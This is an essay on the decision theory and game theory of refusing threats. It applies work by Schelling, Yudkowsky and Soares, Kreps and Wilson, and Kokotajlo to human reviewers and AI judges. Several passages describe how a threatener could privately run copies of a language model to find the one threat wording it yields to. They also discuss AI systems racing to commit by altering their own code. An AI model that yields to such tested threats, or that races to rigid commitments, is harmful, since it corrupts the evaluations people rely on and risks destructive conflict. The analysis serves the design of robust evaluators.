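Threateners can write programs too. A company might submit one that ruins any evaluator who refuses, regardless of the evaluator's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when players have very strong powers of commitment and disclosure, almost any achievable outcome can be stable, provided each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold them to. In the one-shot game between the company and the reviewer, the stable outcomes include one where the company stays silent and one where the reviewer yields. Better commitment technology therefore doesn't by itself favour the target. Who benefits may depend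 on who commits first, as it did for Schelling's buyer and seller.

Showing the code can also expose weaknesses. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that might avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also learn where the country is easiest to attack, so it may refuse to admit them. They propose a device that discloses information only to players whose own devices commit them to the right behaviour. An evaluator that publishes its code faces a similar risk, since a company can study the code for a way to manipulate the grade.

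DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that such transparency and commitment were beyond the systems of the time. Language models are a difficult case because their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and a threatener cannot find out whether a model yields by reading its code. If he obtains a copy, however, he can run it and watch what it does. If the copy refuses thousands of times, he has much better evidence than a person's promise could give him, and that evidence applies to every identical copy under the same conditions.

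The same copy lets the threatener test his threats in private. Suppose a model refuses 999 threats out of 1,000 but reliably yields to one particular wording. A threatener who sent threats at random would lose money. But if he can test all 1,000 first, he can send the one that works, and use it against every other copy too. So, like the kidnapper who picks his victim, he cares about the model's weakest case and not its average.

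The threatener must also decide whether the code he has seen is actually running. An operator could publish a program that never yields and run another that does. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that two files match, but not which file a distant computer is using. Some processors can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, though the threatener then has to trust the manufacturer. The operator could also use a smart contract, a program that runs on a shared network so that no single party can quietly alter it. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention smart contracts as a way to help players cooperate.

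Even perfect proof of which program is running won't make its refusal credible if the operator can overrule the program, retrain it or restore an older version. A company that can't get the program to give in will threaten the operator instead. Schelling noticed the same problem with the house buyer's bet, which shifts the negotiation to a third party who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede. An operator that depends on the company for most of its income is a poor choice of third party.

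## Is it rational to refuse once the threat has been made?

Suppose a reviewer has adopted a refusal policy without binding herself to it by any of these methods, and she receives a credible threat anyway. With the earlier numbers, she loses 100 by yielding and 300 by refusing. Her policy was meant to prevent the threat, and it is too late for that. If she expects no more threats and nobody will learn what she does, she seems to lose an extra 200 by refusing without gaining anything. Philosophers disagree about whether she should still refuse.

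### Blackmail by a good predictor

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called the mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost him and his target $1 million each if it became public. He has written a program that will publish it unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours, and he cannot stop the program once it is running. He doesn't want to ruin himself, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay, and he predicts perfectly. She receives a letter saying that the program is running.

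Under causal decision theory, the most popular account of rational choice, a blackmail victim should compare what each act would cause from now on. She loses $1,000 by paying and $1 million by refusing, so she should pay. If she had seen the blackmail coming, she would have had good reason to buy a device that forced her to refuse, because the blackmailer would then have left her alone. Without the device she pays, and the blackmailer targets her because he can foresee that she will.

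Yudkowsky and Soares think the victim should refuse, even after she has received the letter. Under their functional decision theory, an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. If her procedure leads her to pay, the blackmailer predicts this and she loses $1,000. If it leads her to refuse, he predicts that and never starts the program.

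A perfect predictor would never send a refuser the letter, so the harder case is a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose he wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), and a policy of paying costs $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she should still refuse, although she knows that he has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1 million. If he makes this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, she should pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, apparently a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110.)

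The same comparison works for any threat. Let *a* be the chance that a threatener targets someone who would yield, and *b* the chance that he targets someone who would refuse. If yielding costs *Y* and the threatened harm is *H*, a policy of refusing is better when

*b*/*a* < *Y*/*H*

For the reviewer, this is the earlier threshold of one-third, and in the mechanical blackmail case it is 1/1,000. If the harm is huge compared with the demand, even a functional decision theorist should yield unless the threatener hardly ever misjudges people.

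### The argument for refusing

The case for refusing after the threat has arrived has three premises:

1. The threatener decided whether to threaten her by predicting what she would do.
2. His prediction depends on her decision procedure closely enough that a policy of refusing leaves her better off, on average, than a policy of yielding.
3. If a policy is the best one to have, it is rational to act on it, even when the act makes her worse off.

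The first premise is false of some threateners. The spammers who claimed to have compromising videos made no predictions about anyone in particular. Others do predict, but from facts that have little to do with how the target reasons. A company's lawyer who knows only the reviewer's job title would have made the same guess whatever she decides today. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a good predictor and his target to two calculators working out the same sum, which don't affect each other but give the same answer because they do the same arithmetic. A colleague who has watched the reviewer make decisions for years may come close to reproducing her reasoning, but the lawyer does not.

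The second premise requires a strong connection between prediction and policy. If a policy of refusing only halved the number of threats the reviewer received, she would still do better to yield, because refusing is better for her only if it cuts the number to less than a third.

Both premises are easiest to satisfy when the target is software. Yudkowsky and Soares note that programs are easier to copy than brains, and often easier to predict. Suppose a company privately runs three test copies of an AI judge (a language model used to grade or approve things) and threatens the real judge only if all three yield. A judge that receives the threat cannot tell which of the four it is, so there is a 75% chance that it is a test copy. If it is a test copy, refusing spares the real judge a loss of 100, but if it is the real judge, refusing adds 200 to its loss. Assuming that the other copies would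 yield and that every copy aims to protect the real judge, refusing gains 25 on average (0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200), so the judge should refuse even under causal decision theory.

A defender of functional decision theory has similarly suggested that a person who receives a blackmail letter may be only a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's reasoning. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself. That seems right for people, but an AI judge has less reason to be sure that it is the real version.

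Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory lacks a method for working out what depends on what. A decision procedure is a fixed mathematical function, so asking what would have happened if it had given a different output means supposing something mathematically false. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no general method for handling such suppositions. We can trace the connection if the company has run copies of the model, but nobody knows how to calculate how much a kidnapper's hunch about a family depends on the family's reasoning.

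He also argues that the theory makes too much depend on one person's choice. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so the theory tells him to have children. But he is already alive, so his existence is surely not a reason to make himself miserable.

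### Is it rational to act on a good policy?

The third premise is the most disputed. Schwarz asks us to imagine that we can avoid ruin by paying $1 once. He thinks it would be insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse receive fewer threats, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

This case is rarer than it looks. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1 million, functional decision theory favours refusing only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. Someone who has received the blackmail letter might doubt that anyone can predict refusals that accurately. But Schwarz stipulates an extremely reliable blackmailer, and his objection stands if such a blackmailer is possible.

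Schwarz also measures success differently from Yudkowsky and Soares. People who pay do far better than those who refuse if we compare only people who have received a blackmail letter, but refusers may do better among everyone a blackmailer might consider, because they receive fewer letters. Schwarz grants that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average, but he prefers to compare how agents do in a given situation, regardless of how they got there. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does best in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend only on how an agent behaves and not on which theory the agent follows, though they admit that they have no precise definition of fairness.

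The dispute is older than functional decision theory. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you do intend to drink it, the money will arrive hours before you are due to drink, and you are then free to change your mind. But you know that by then you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could intend to.

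Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that you should drink the toxin. He thinks a way of making decisions should be judged by everything it makes possible, and only someone who would drink the toxin can form the intention to drink it and get the money. His rule is that it is rational to keep a commitment if you still expect to be better off than if you had never made it. By this rule you should drink, because $1 million and a day's illness is better than neither. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, replies that an intention can be rational without making the intended act rational.

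Gauthier's rule gives less support to refusing threats. In 1984 he argued that it could be rational to carry out a deterrent threat after it failed. He withdrew that argument in 1994, because someone who carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if he had never made it. Similarly, a target who refuses a single threat ends up worse off than if she had never adopted a refusal policy. Without the policy, the reviewer would have yielded and lost 100, but if she keeps to it she loses 300. By Gauthier's rule, she should therefore abandon it.

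But Gauthier also allows an agent to judge a policy by its effects over many cases. Suppose threateners would make twelve threats a year against the reviewer if she yielded, but make only one because she refuses. She loses 300 by refusing that threat, compared with the 1,200 she would have lost without the policy, so she should refuse. If she would lose 5,000 by refusing it, she should yield. Gauthier argued similarly that people who issue threats cannot rationally and sincerely adopt a policy that might require them to bring disaster on themselves. So on his account the reviewer can sincerely refuse ordinary threats but not ruinous ones, and a threatener who understands this will threaten to ruin her.

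Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considered a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If deterrence failed, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form such an intention and wrong to carry it out. He also argued that a rational and morally good person cannot form it, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. She would first have to corrupt her own values, perhaps by undergoing re-education. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, contrasts Anthony Kenny, who avoided the paradox by holding that forming the intention is also wrong, with Gauthier, who at the time avoided it by holding that carrying out the intention is right.

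A reviewer who refuses to yield mostly harms herself, so she doesn't need to corrupt herself in Kavka's sense. A government that lets a hostage die is closer to Kavka's nuclear power. In both cases, though, a sincere intention to refuse may require a change in what the target wants. Schwarz suggests designing agents with a vengeful streak, who would rather ruin the blackmailer along with themselves than submit. For such an agent, refusing is the best choice even under causal decision theory. But the feeling would have to be strong enough that, in the mechanical blackmail, she valued her defiance at more than $999,000. She might also refuse when the threatener had never considered whether she would yield, and gain nothing in return.

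An employer who writes rules for reviewers, or an engineer who designs an AI judge, can mostly set this dispute aside, because they choose a policy before any threat arrives. Schwarz agrees that the engineer should consider how often a design would attract blackmail. The dispute matters more to someone who has already received a threat and can still yield. For that person, the argument for refusing seems persuasive only if the threatener predicted their decision and the threatened harm isn't many times worse than yielding.

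### Commitment races

A functional decision theorist refuses because the threat depends on a prediction of what she will do. A threatener can remove that dependence by committing to threaten everyone and punish every refusal, without finding out who would yield. Refusers then receive as many threats as anyone else, so by the formula above she should yield. She could instead adopt a policy of refusing even these threateners, so that they gain nothing by ignoring her policy. But a threatener who foresees this has a reason to commit before he learns her policy.

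Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how agents who care only about future consequences give in to commitments they have learned about, so each wants to commit before learning of the other's. In Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing out his steering wheel, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

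The payoffs from the first game between the company and the reviewer show how this might happen. The company's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Reviewer has not committed herself | Reviewer has committed herself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Company has not committed itself | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Company has committed itself to threaten and punish | +5, −2 | −1, −10 |

If the company cannot tell whether the reviewer has committed herself to refusing, it gains on average by going ahead whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that she has not. Suppose the company will commit itself unless it sees that she has done so first. She then loses 2 if she remains uncommitted. If she commits herself, she loses nothing if the company notices in time and 10 if it doesn't, so she should commit only if the company is more than 80% likely to notice. A secret refusal policy would not deter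 the company, and she would lose 10 instead of 2.

One objection to Kokotajlo is that intelligent agents would see the crash coming. He replies that each agent has an incentive to commit itself before it has thought for long enough, because the other may commit itself first. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but had no way to bind herself to do it. Another objection is that people rarely fight ruinous battles over threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system might commit itself simply by altering its own code, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is serious, and does not predict disaster by default.

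Someone could try to avoid the race by not thinking about the other side's commitments until they have made their own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally relied on this idea, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A way to stop small disagreements from becoming disasters may survive the flaw. For example, two parties dividing 100 might each commit to taking 51. If both fight to the end, they may destroy everything over an overlap of 2. If they have instead committed to destroying only twice the overlap and sharing the rest equally, each still gets 48. Under this rule, a party gains nothing by demanding too much, since one that demands 51 when the other wants 50 ends up with 49. But the rule helps only if both sides adopt it, and a verdict of "approve" or "reject" is harder to divide than a sum of money.

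Commitments can also be conditional. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by DiGiovanni, was published in June 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute concerned with conflict between AI systems. In the model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource using programs that can respond to each other. Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would accept. Otherwise, it would insist on at least half and fight if they disagree. Before bargaining begins, each agent can commit to limits on the program it will use, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or spend more time preparing. Bargaining starts once each knows which program the other has chosen.

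The agents in this model have options besides a rigid demand and surrender. Alice could commit early to treating both sides impartially and settle the details once she has learned more. She could also close her channel, so that Bob gains nothing by committing to a high demand while she prepares. Closing it is risky because Bob may close his too. If Alice then insists on 50% and Bob on 70%, each does whatever their program specifies for a failed negotiation, which may mean fighting.

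DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents predict each other well or reach a stable outcome, and leaves the main implications for later work. The model therefore shows how a collision could happen, but not how likely one is or which programs would prevent it. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither side has private information and that only two agents interact at a time. Evaluators often face threateners with private information, and how they respond to one affects what others expect. DiGiovanni does not expect the assumptions about credibility and private information to change which remedies are most promising, but leaving out reputation makes the model harder to apply to an agency that deals with hundreds of companies.

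### Threats and hard bargains

Two parties can end up in conflict even if neither intends to bully the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that are each committed to punishing bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard definitions of a reasonable agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

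Suppose laboratories A and B are dividing 100 hours on a shared machine. Each values every hour it uses equally, but B can use at most 50. Nash's definition gives them 50 hours each, since no other division has a larger product than 50 × 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A twice as much as B, about 67 hours to 33, because A could have used up to 100 hours and B only 50. If each laboratory prefers the definition that favours it, together they demand 117 hours. Each thinks its demand is fair, and if both have sworn never to yield to bullies, neither will back down.

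Gauthier gives an example of a threat that seems fair. Two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and the one further along plans to stop contributing because he knows his neighbour needs the lane anyway. She says she will let it fall into disrepair if he stops. Gauthier counts this as a threat because carrying it out would hurt her as well. By contrast, a farmer who says he won't help with your harvest unless you help with his is not threatening you. But the woman on the lane is only asking her neighbour to do his share. If he has a policy of never yielding to threats, he can use it as an excuse to make her do all the work.

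Evaluators also receive hard but fair demands. A company may tell a reviewer that it will appeal unless she corrects a mistake in her calculations. If she treats this as a threat and refuses to look, the policy she uses to protect her independence will also leave the mistake uncorrected. As with the client who wanted a softer finding, she should ask whether the company wants her to change her verdict for any reason other than the evidence.

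An agency could publish this rule along with the legitimate ways to challenge a verdict, such as new data or a formal appeal. Companies would then know in advance what the agency will refuse, and reviewers would know which challenges they still have to answer. Two AI systems from different developers, however, may have no common authority to publish such a rule. Even if both were built never to yield to threats, they could still end up fighting over whether a demand was a threat.

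## What happens when threats are repeated or escalated?

A safety agency may deal with the same companies for decades, and each company can find out how the agency responded to earlier threats. Refusing one threat may therefore discourage the next. But a company can ruin one reviewer to frighten the others, or ask for so little at a time that refusing never seems worthwhile.

### The chain-store paradox

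In 1978 Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop, and if it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. A price war hurts both, but it seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

A reviewer is in the same position if 20 companies could threaten her one after another, each knowing how she answered the earlier ones. Suppose every company carries out its threat if she refuses, so she loses 150 by refusing and 100 by yielding. She loses 50 more by refusing the first company, but if that deters just one of the others, she avoids a loss of at least 100.

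Selten showed that this plan fails when you reason backward from the last company. When the 20th company threatens her, she has no later companies to deter, so she yields. Because the 20th company will threaten her whatever she did earlier, she gains nothing by refusing the 19th. The same reasoning applies to every earlier company, so she yields to all 20 and loses 2,000.

*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) recounts that Selten himself thought the prediction implausible. His argument reasons backward from the last threat, so it requires everyone to know which threat that will be. If another threat is always likely enough, there is no last one to start from. But evaluators often do have a known last round, such as the end of a fixed term.

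### How a small doubt restores a reputation

Selten's argument also requires the companies to be certain of what the reviewer wants. Kreps and Wilson (1982) dropped that assumption in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. In their version, the companies think there is a small chance that she would rather suffer the harm than yield. Even if she would rather yield, she can then refuse so that the companies remain unsure. If she ever yields, they learn her preference, and the argument applies from then on.

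Suppose a company breaks even on threatening an evaluator if she yields half the time. It will threaten her only if it thinks she is less than 50% likely to refuse. Each time she refuses such a threat, the probability people assign to her being someone who always refuses at least doubles. If that probability starts at 10%, it reaches at least 80% after three refusals, and then nobody would threaten her. So only a few companies can ever find it worthwhile to test her.

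In general, if a company breaks even when she yields with probability *q*\*, and *n* possible threats remain (including its own), it stays silent when its suspicion is above

(1 − *q*\*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q*\* at 50% and suspicion at 10%, companies make no threat while at least four chances to threaten her remain, because 10% is more than 1/16. The first 17 of the 20 companies therefore don't threaten her. The 18th does, and an ordinary reviewer refuses with probability one-third. Including the chance that she is a born refuser, the probability of refusal is 40%. If she refuses, suspicion rises to 25%.

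| Company breaks even if she yields | Threats that must remain if suspicion is 10% | If suspicion is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 4 | 10 |
| 25% of the time | 9 | 25 |
| 3% of the time | 76 | 227 |

A suspicion of one in a thousand can be enough to protect a reviewer when the threatener has a modest amount to gain. The last row is closer to the case of someone reviewing a very valuable product, who would need a long career ahead of her for the same suspicion to protect her.

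These figures assume that the reviewer gains more from being left alone (100) than she loses by refusing instead of yielding (50). With the harm of 300 used earlier, she loses 200 by refusing. In that case, Kreps and Wilson find that companies still stay silent early in a long enough series, but play near the end becomes more complicated. The reviewer must also care enough about future threats. If each threat matters less than a third as much to her as the one before it, an ordinary reviewer yields to the first company that tests her.

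Even if every company knows that she is ordinary, she may still refuse if each company is unsure whether the others know. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) develop this idea in a companion paper.

Companies may also learn about her in other ways, such as from a former colleague who tells them that she is easily frightened. Dilmé and Kolb add a steady flow of such information to the model. Over a long career the truth tends to come out, but she also has more reason to protect her reputation because she may face many more threats. They prove that even a slight suspicion can still deter threats early in a long series if refusing does her little enough harm. If the information is very revealing and refusing does her a lot of harm, the suspicion may not deter threats, however long the series.

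Kreps and Wilson admit that their result depends on which small doubt they assume, and suspect that a clever choice of doubt could produce almost any outcome. I think this is a serious limitation. Their model explains how a reputation for refusing could deter threats, but anyone relying on such a reputation needs evidence of what threateners actually suspect.

### When the threatener has the reputation

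*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) studies a pressure group that wants the same favour, such as a permit, from a series of officials. Earlier models of officials who face a bribe or a punishment assumed that the threats were credible, but in this model the group has to earn its credibility.

The group meets the officials one at a time and offers each a payment. An official who accepts grants the group a favour worth π to it and loses *m*, the moral burden of corruption or the expected penalty for getting caught. If an official refuses, the group can spend *c* to inflict harm *r*. A fraction α of officials will consider a deal, and the rest always refuse. Officials see what happened to those before them, but they don't know whether the group is tough, meaning it always punishes refusal, or weak, meaning it punishes only when it benefits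 from doing so.

An official who will consider a deal accepts if the payment is at least *m* minus *r* times the chance of punishment. The threat therefore reduces the bribe the group has to pay. If the group ever fails to punish a refusal, everyone learns that it is weak, and it has to pay the full *m* from then on.

With *n* officials left, counting the current one, even a weak group punishes every refusal if the officials' belief that it is tough is at least

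*c* / [α<sup>*n*−1</sup> (1 + *r*/*c*)<sup>*n*−2</sup> *r*]

This applies until the last official, whom a weak group never punishes. The paper's example has ten officials, all open to a deal (α = 1), with *m* = 3, *c* = 1 and *r* = 1.3. The last two columns below assume the officials think there is a 10% chance that the group is tough.

| Officials left | Belief needed for certain punishment | Chance that a refusal is punished | Bribe |
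|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 100% | 1.70 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 100% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 69% | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 30% | 2.61 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 13% | 2.83 |
| 1 | – | 10% | 2.87 |

The group punishes early refusers most reliably because it then has the most officials left to frighten. If the first official refuses, the group spends 1 on punishing her and saves about 8.1 in bribes to the other nine. With five officials left, it saves only about 1.6, which still exceeds the cost. With four left, it would save about 0.7 if officials still saw a 10% chance that the group was tough, so a weak group punishes only some of the time. Since a tough group always punishes, a punishment at that stage is stronger evidence of toughness. It raises officials' estimate to about 15%, just enough for the savings to cover the cost of punishing.

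Nobody in this example refuses, so the group gets its discount without punishing anyone. In an agency where everyone has been giving in, the first person to refuse is in the most danger, and the agency should have its lawyers and money ready before she refuses.

Having a few stubborn colleagues helps only a little. If a fifth of officials always refuse (α = 0.8), some will refuse no matter whom the group has punished, so the belief needed with five officials left rises from 0.06 to 0.15. But at a belief of 0.10, the group still punishes every refusal until five officials are left.

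If the harm is greater than *m*, the payment becomes negative, meaning the official pays the group. With *r* = 4 and certain punishment, for example, each official grants the permit and pays the group 1. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that a lobby and a mafia may differ only in how much harm they can do and how cheaply they can do it.

An evaluator can also make threats. Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, took bribes from defendants. Two men he had sentenced to death, neither of whom had bribed him, asked for new trials. In 1996 Judge Richard Posner wrote that an incentive to favour the prosecution did not mean Maloney had favoured it more than he otherwise would have. A year later the law professor Ian Ayres criticised this reasoning, arguing that a corrupt judge has reason to be harsh to defendants who don't pay, so that later ones will pay more. Dal Bó and colleagues agree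 with Ayres, because in their model even a judge who expects few more defendants has this incentive. The model can't show that any particular sentence was too heavy, but it is a good reason to review the sentences of defendants who didn't pay.

### When both sides may be stubborn

If the reviewer and the company both have reputations to protect, neither wants to give in first. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this as a war of attrition, a contest in which continuing hurts both sides and each hopes the other will quit. Either side may be obstinate, meaning it will never accept less than its first demand, and a side that isn't can pretend to be. The following example uses a simpler version of the model from Levin (2006), also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*.

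Suppose a company and a reviewer are arguing over 100 in unpaid fees. Each demands 60, each is 10% likely to be obstinate, and each week of delay reduces the value of any settlement by 5%. A side that gives in gets 40. Waiting another week costs it 2 (5% of 40), but it gains 20 if the other side gives in, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other side is at least 10% likely to give in that week. In equilibrium, each side gives in at exactly that rate, which leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

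After 23 weeks, any side that was only pretending to be obstinate has given up. If both sides are still holding out, both are obstinate and the dispute never ends. This happens 1% of the time. An ordinary side gets 40 on average, the same as if it had given in on the first day, so two ordinary sides waste 20 between them.

Small differences in strength can settle the dispute immediately. If the company thinks the reviewer is only 1% likely to be obstinate, she gives in at the start 90% of the time. If she is as likely to be obstinate as the company but delay costs her 10% a week because she needs the money, she gives in at the start 68% of the time. Asking for less also helps her. If she asks for 55 instead of 60 and everything else is equal, the company gives in at the start 23% of the time.

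In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Their subjects imitated obstinate bargainers, broadly as the theory predicts.

A company that keeps complaining is also trying to outlast the evaluator, although a verdict is harder to split than a fee. Kreps and Wilson point out that if only one side expects many more rounds, the other has little reason to fight hard for its reputation. A contractor on her last assignment is therefore a weak opponent for a company that expects to submit dozens of products. Her agency expects to review those products, so it has more reason to hold out and should take over the dispute.

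### Escalation by small steps

A threatener can avoid this kind of fight by keeping each demand too small to provoke one. Strategists call this salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term back to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of having cut off his rivals like slices of salami. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

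Suppose a company asks a reviewer to move a warning from the summary of her report to an appendix. Next it asks her to write "possible" before "liver damage", and then to leave out one of the cases. It makes ten such demands. Giving in to each one does her 10 units of harm, and the company threatens to do her 30 units of harm if she refuses. She compares the two each time and gives in. By the end she has suffered 100 units of harm, and the report no longer contains an effective warning. She would have done better to refuse the first demand and suffer the 30 units of harm.

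If she had known that all ten demands were coming, she would have refused the first and lost 30 instead of 100. Even at the seventh demand, she would have lost another 40 by continuing to yield, compared with 30 by refusing. This assumes that the company gives up after one refusal. If it can do the same harm each time she refuses, refusing from the start is better only if the company does that harm no more than three times.

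Usually she can't know how many demands are coming. Schelling observed that someone who demands a retreat of one mile can hardly prove that he won't demand a second, unless he has a long record of keeping his word. She therefore has little reason to believe the company's promise that this is the last change. If the first demand is either the only one or the first of ten, she should refuse it when the chance of a series is above 22%. If the company carries out only half of its threats, her average loss from refusing is 15, and she should refuse when that chance is above 6%.

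Schelling also described how to test a commitment without openly challenging it. The challenger takes a small step and, if he meets resistance, says it was a mistake. If nobody objects, the step becomes a precedent. A company might circulate a softened draft of the reviewer's report, pretending it was an accident, and see whether she corrects it.

The economist Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that a threatener gains nothing by escalating in small steps if the target's response is predictable enough. He should instead make his best single demand at the start and repeat it. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023) adds small changes in the target's circumstances that the threatener can't see. A slightly larger demand then makes her quit only if she was already near her limit and her circumstances happen to be bad at the time. If he halves the increase, he gains half as much but runs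 only about a quarter of the risk that she quits. Some step is therefore always small enough to be worth taking, and he keeps escalating until she quits.

In the simplest version of Gieczewski's model, the target considers only the current demand. A target who looks ahead may be able to stop the escalation by treating any increase as a sign of much larger ones and quitting immediately. She has to see the increase clearly to do this, which is a good reason to set a limit that anyone can tell has been crossed.

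### What a fixed line gains and costs

The reviewer could adopt a rule of changing a finding only in response to new evidence submitted in writing. She then wouldn't have to decide whether the word "possible" is worth defending, and the company couldn't learn how much she will tolerate by watching which requests she grants. A rule against "significant" changes would be much weaker, because the company could argue that each request was insignificant.

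*Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models bargaining in which a proposer makes repeated offers and a responder can only accept or reject them. Once the responder accepts a bad offer, the proposer knows the responder is weak and offers even less. The responder can protect itself by setting a threshold at the start and rejecting any offer below it without further consideration.

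For example, suppose a union would accept any pay rise above zero. The firm can afford either 10 or 4, and the union doesn't know which. A threshold of 4 gets the union 4 from either kind of firm. A threshold of 10 gets it 10 from a rich firm but nothing from a poor one, so it does better on average only if the firm is more than 40% likely to be rich. If the union sets the threshold at 10 and the firm is poor, they never agree, although both would have preferred 3 to no deal. The union has to accept this, because if it lowered the threshold for a poor firm, a rich one would pretend to be poor.

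A reviewer's rule has similar drawbacks. She will sometimes suffer a harm of 30 for refusing a change that would have harmed her by only 10, even though the company had nothing else to ask for. She will also make people with sensible requests fill in a form. I think the rule is usually worth these drawbacks for findings that affect safety, but much less so for the layout of a report. If the rule covered everything she writes, it would cause so many pointless disputes that her employer would probably soon tell her to ignore it.

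### How refusal policies break

Yielding once in public can destroy a reputation for resisting threats. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a reviewer who yields to the first of 20 companies saves 50, but the other 19 then threaten her and she loses 1,900. They admit that they made reputation easy to destroy, and suggest that its fragility is part of what makes it powerful. Real observers may be more forgiving if the reviewer yielded for an unusual reason, such as a threat to a child, but others will then know that this kind of threat works.

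A policy that survives ordinary threats may fail against ruinous ones, as it does on Gauthier's account, so a company has a reason to threaten something worse. The cost of carrying out the larger threat limits this incentive. With the threatener's earlier numbers (*G* = 100 and *k* = 10), if that cost rises from 20 to 100, the threat is profitable only if the target yields more than 55% of the time, instead of 25%. But some frightening threats cost little more to carry out than mild ones, and this limit does not help the target against those.

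Steady pressure can wear a target down even if it never includes a threat that she would have refused. Schelling noted that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because they can turn off the water and electricity and wait. In 1945, when French troops refused to leave the Aosta Valley in Italy, President Truman cut off the American supplies on which the French army depended, rather than attack the troops. A company can similarly send a reviewer a complaint or a request for records every week. No single one justifies calling a lawyer, but after a year she may agree to almost anything to make them stop. Her employer can give the correspondence to somebody else and keep paying her during the dispute, so that delay is less of a burden on her. An AI judge doesn't get tired, but people can challenge its verdicts again and again with almost no effort or expense.

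A policy of refusing threats can also end when the decision-maker changes. In Hwang's example, a union leader insists that she has no authority to accept less than $10 an hour. The union can abandon that position by removing her and talking to the firm directly. Similarly, a company that can't get a reviewer to yield has a reason to get her replaced or wait until she leaves. Her successor starts without her record of refusals, and the company may test him with a threat in his first week. The agency can make these tactics less attractive by writing the policy into its procedures and announcing, before he takes over, that he will follow it too.

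## Must every threat be refused?

A target who refuses every threat suffers the full harm whenever a threatener wrongly expects her to yield and then carries out the threat. Two proposals aim to reduce that harm without attracting more threats. One is to yield with a set probability, low enough that threateners still don't gain by making threats. The other is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that threateners can target without hurting anyone.

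### Yielding with a set probability

Suppose two people play the ultimatum game with $10, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. She could reject every lower offer, and a proposer who knows this does best to offer $5. But if he offers $4 because he thinks that split is fair, both get nothing.

Yudkowsky described a less wasteful rule in a work of online fiction. The responder sometimes accepts a low offer, but just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making it. If he offers $4 of the $10, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. He keeps $6 when she accepts, so he expects just under $5, slightly less than the $5 he would be certain to get by making a fair offer.

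| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance that she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | $6 | just under 83% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | just under 71% | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | just under 56% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

The rule also helps people who disagree about what is fair. Laboratory A thinks it should get 67 of the 100 hours on the shared machine, while B wants to split them equally. If A offers B 33 hours, B can accept with a probability just under 75% (50/67). They then usually agree, and A gains nothing by exaggerating its idea of a fair share.

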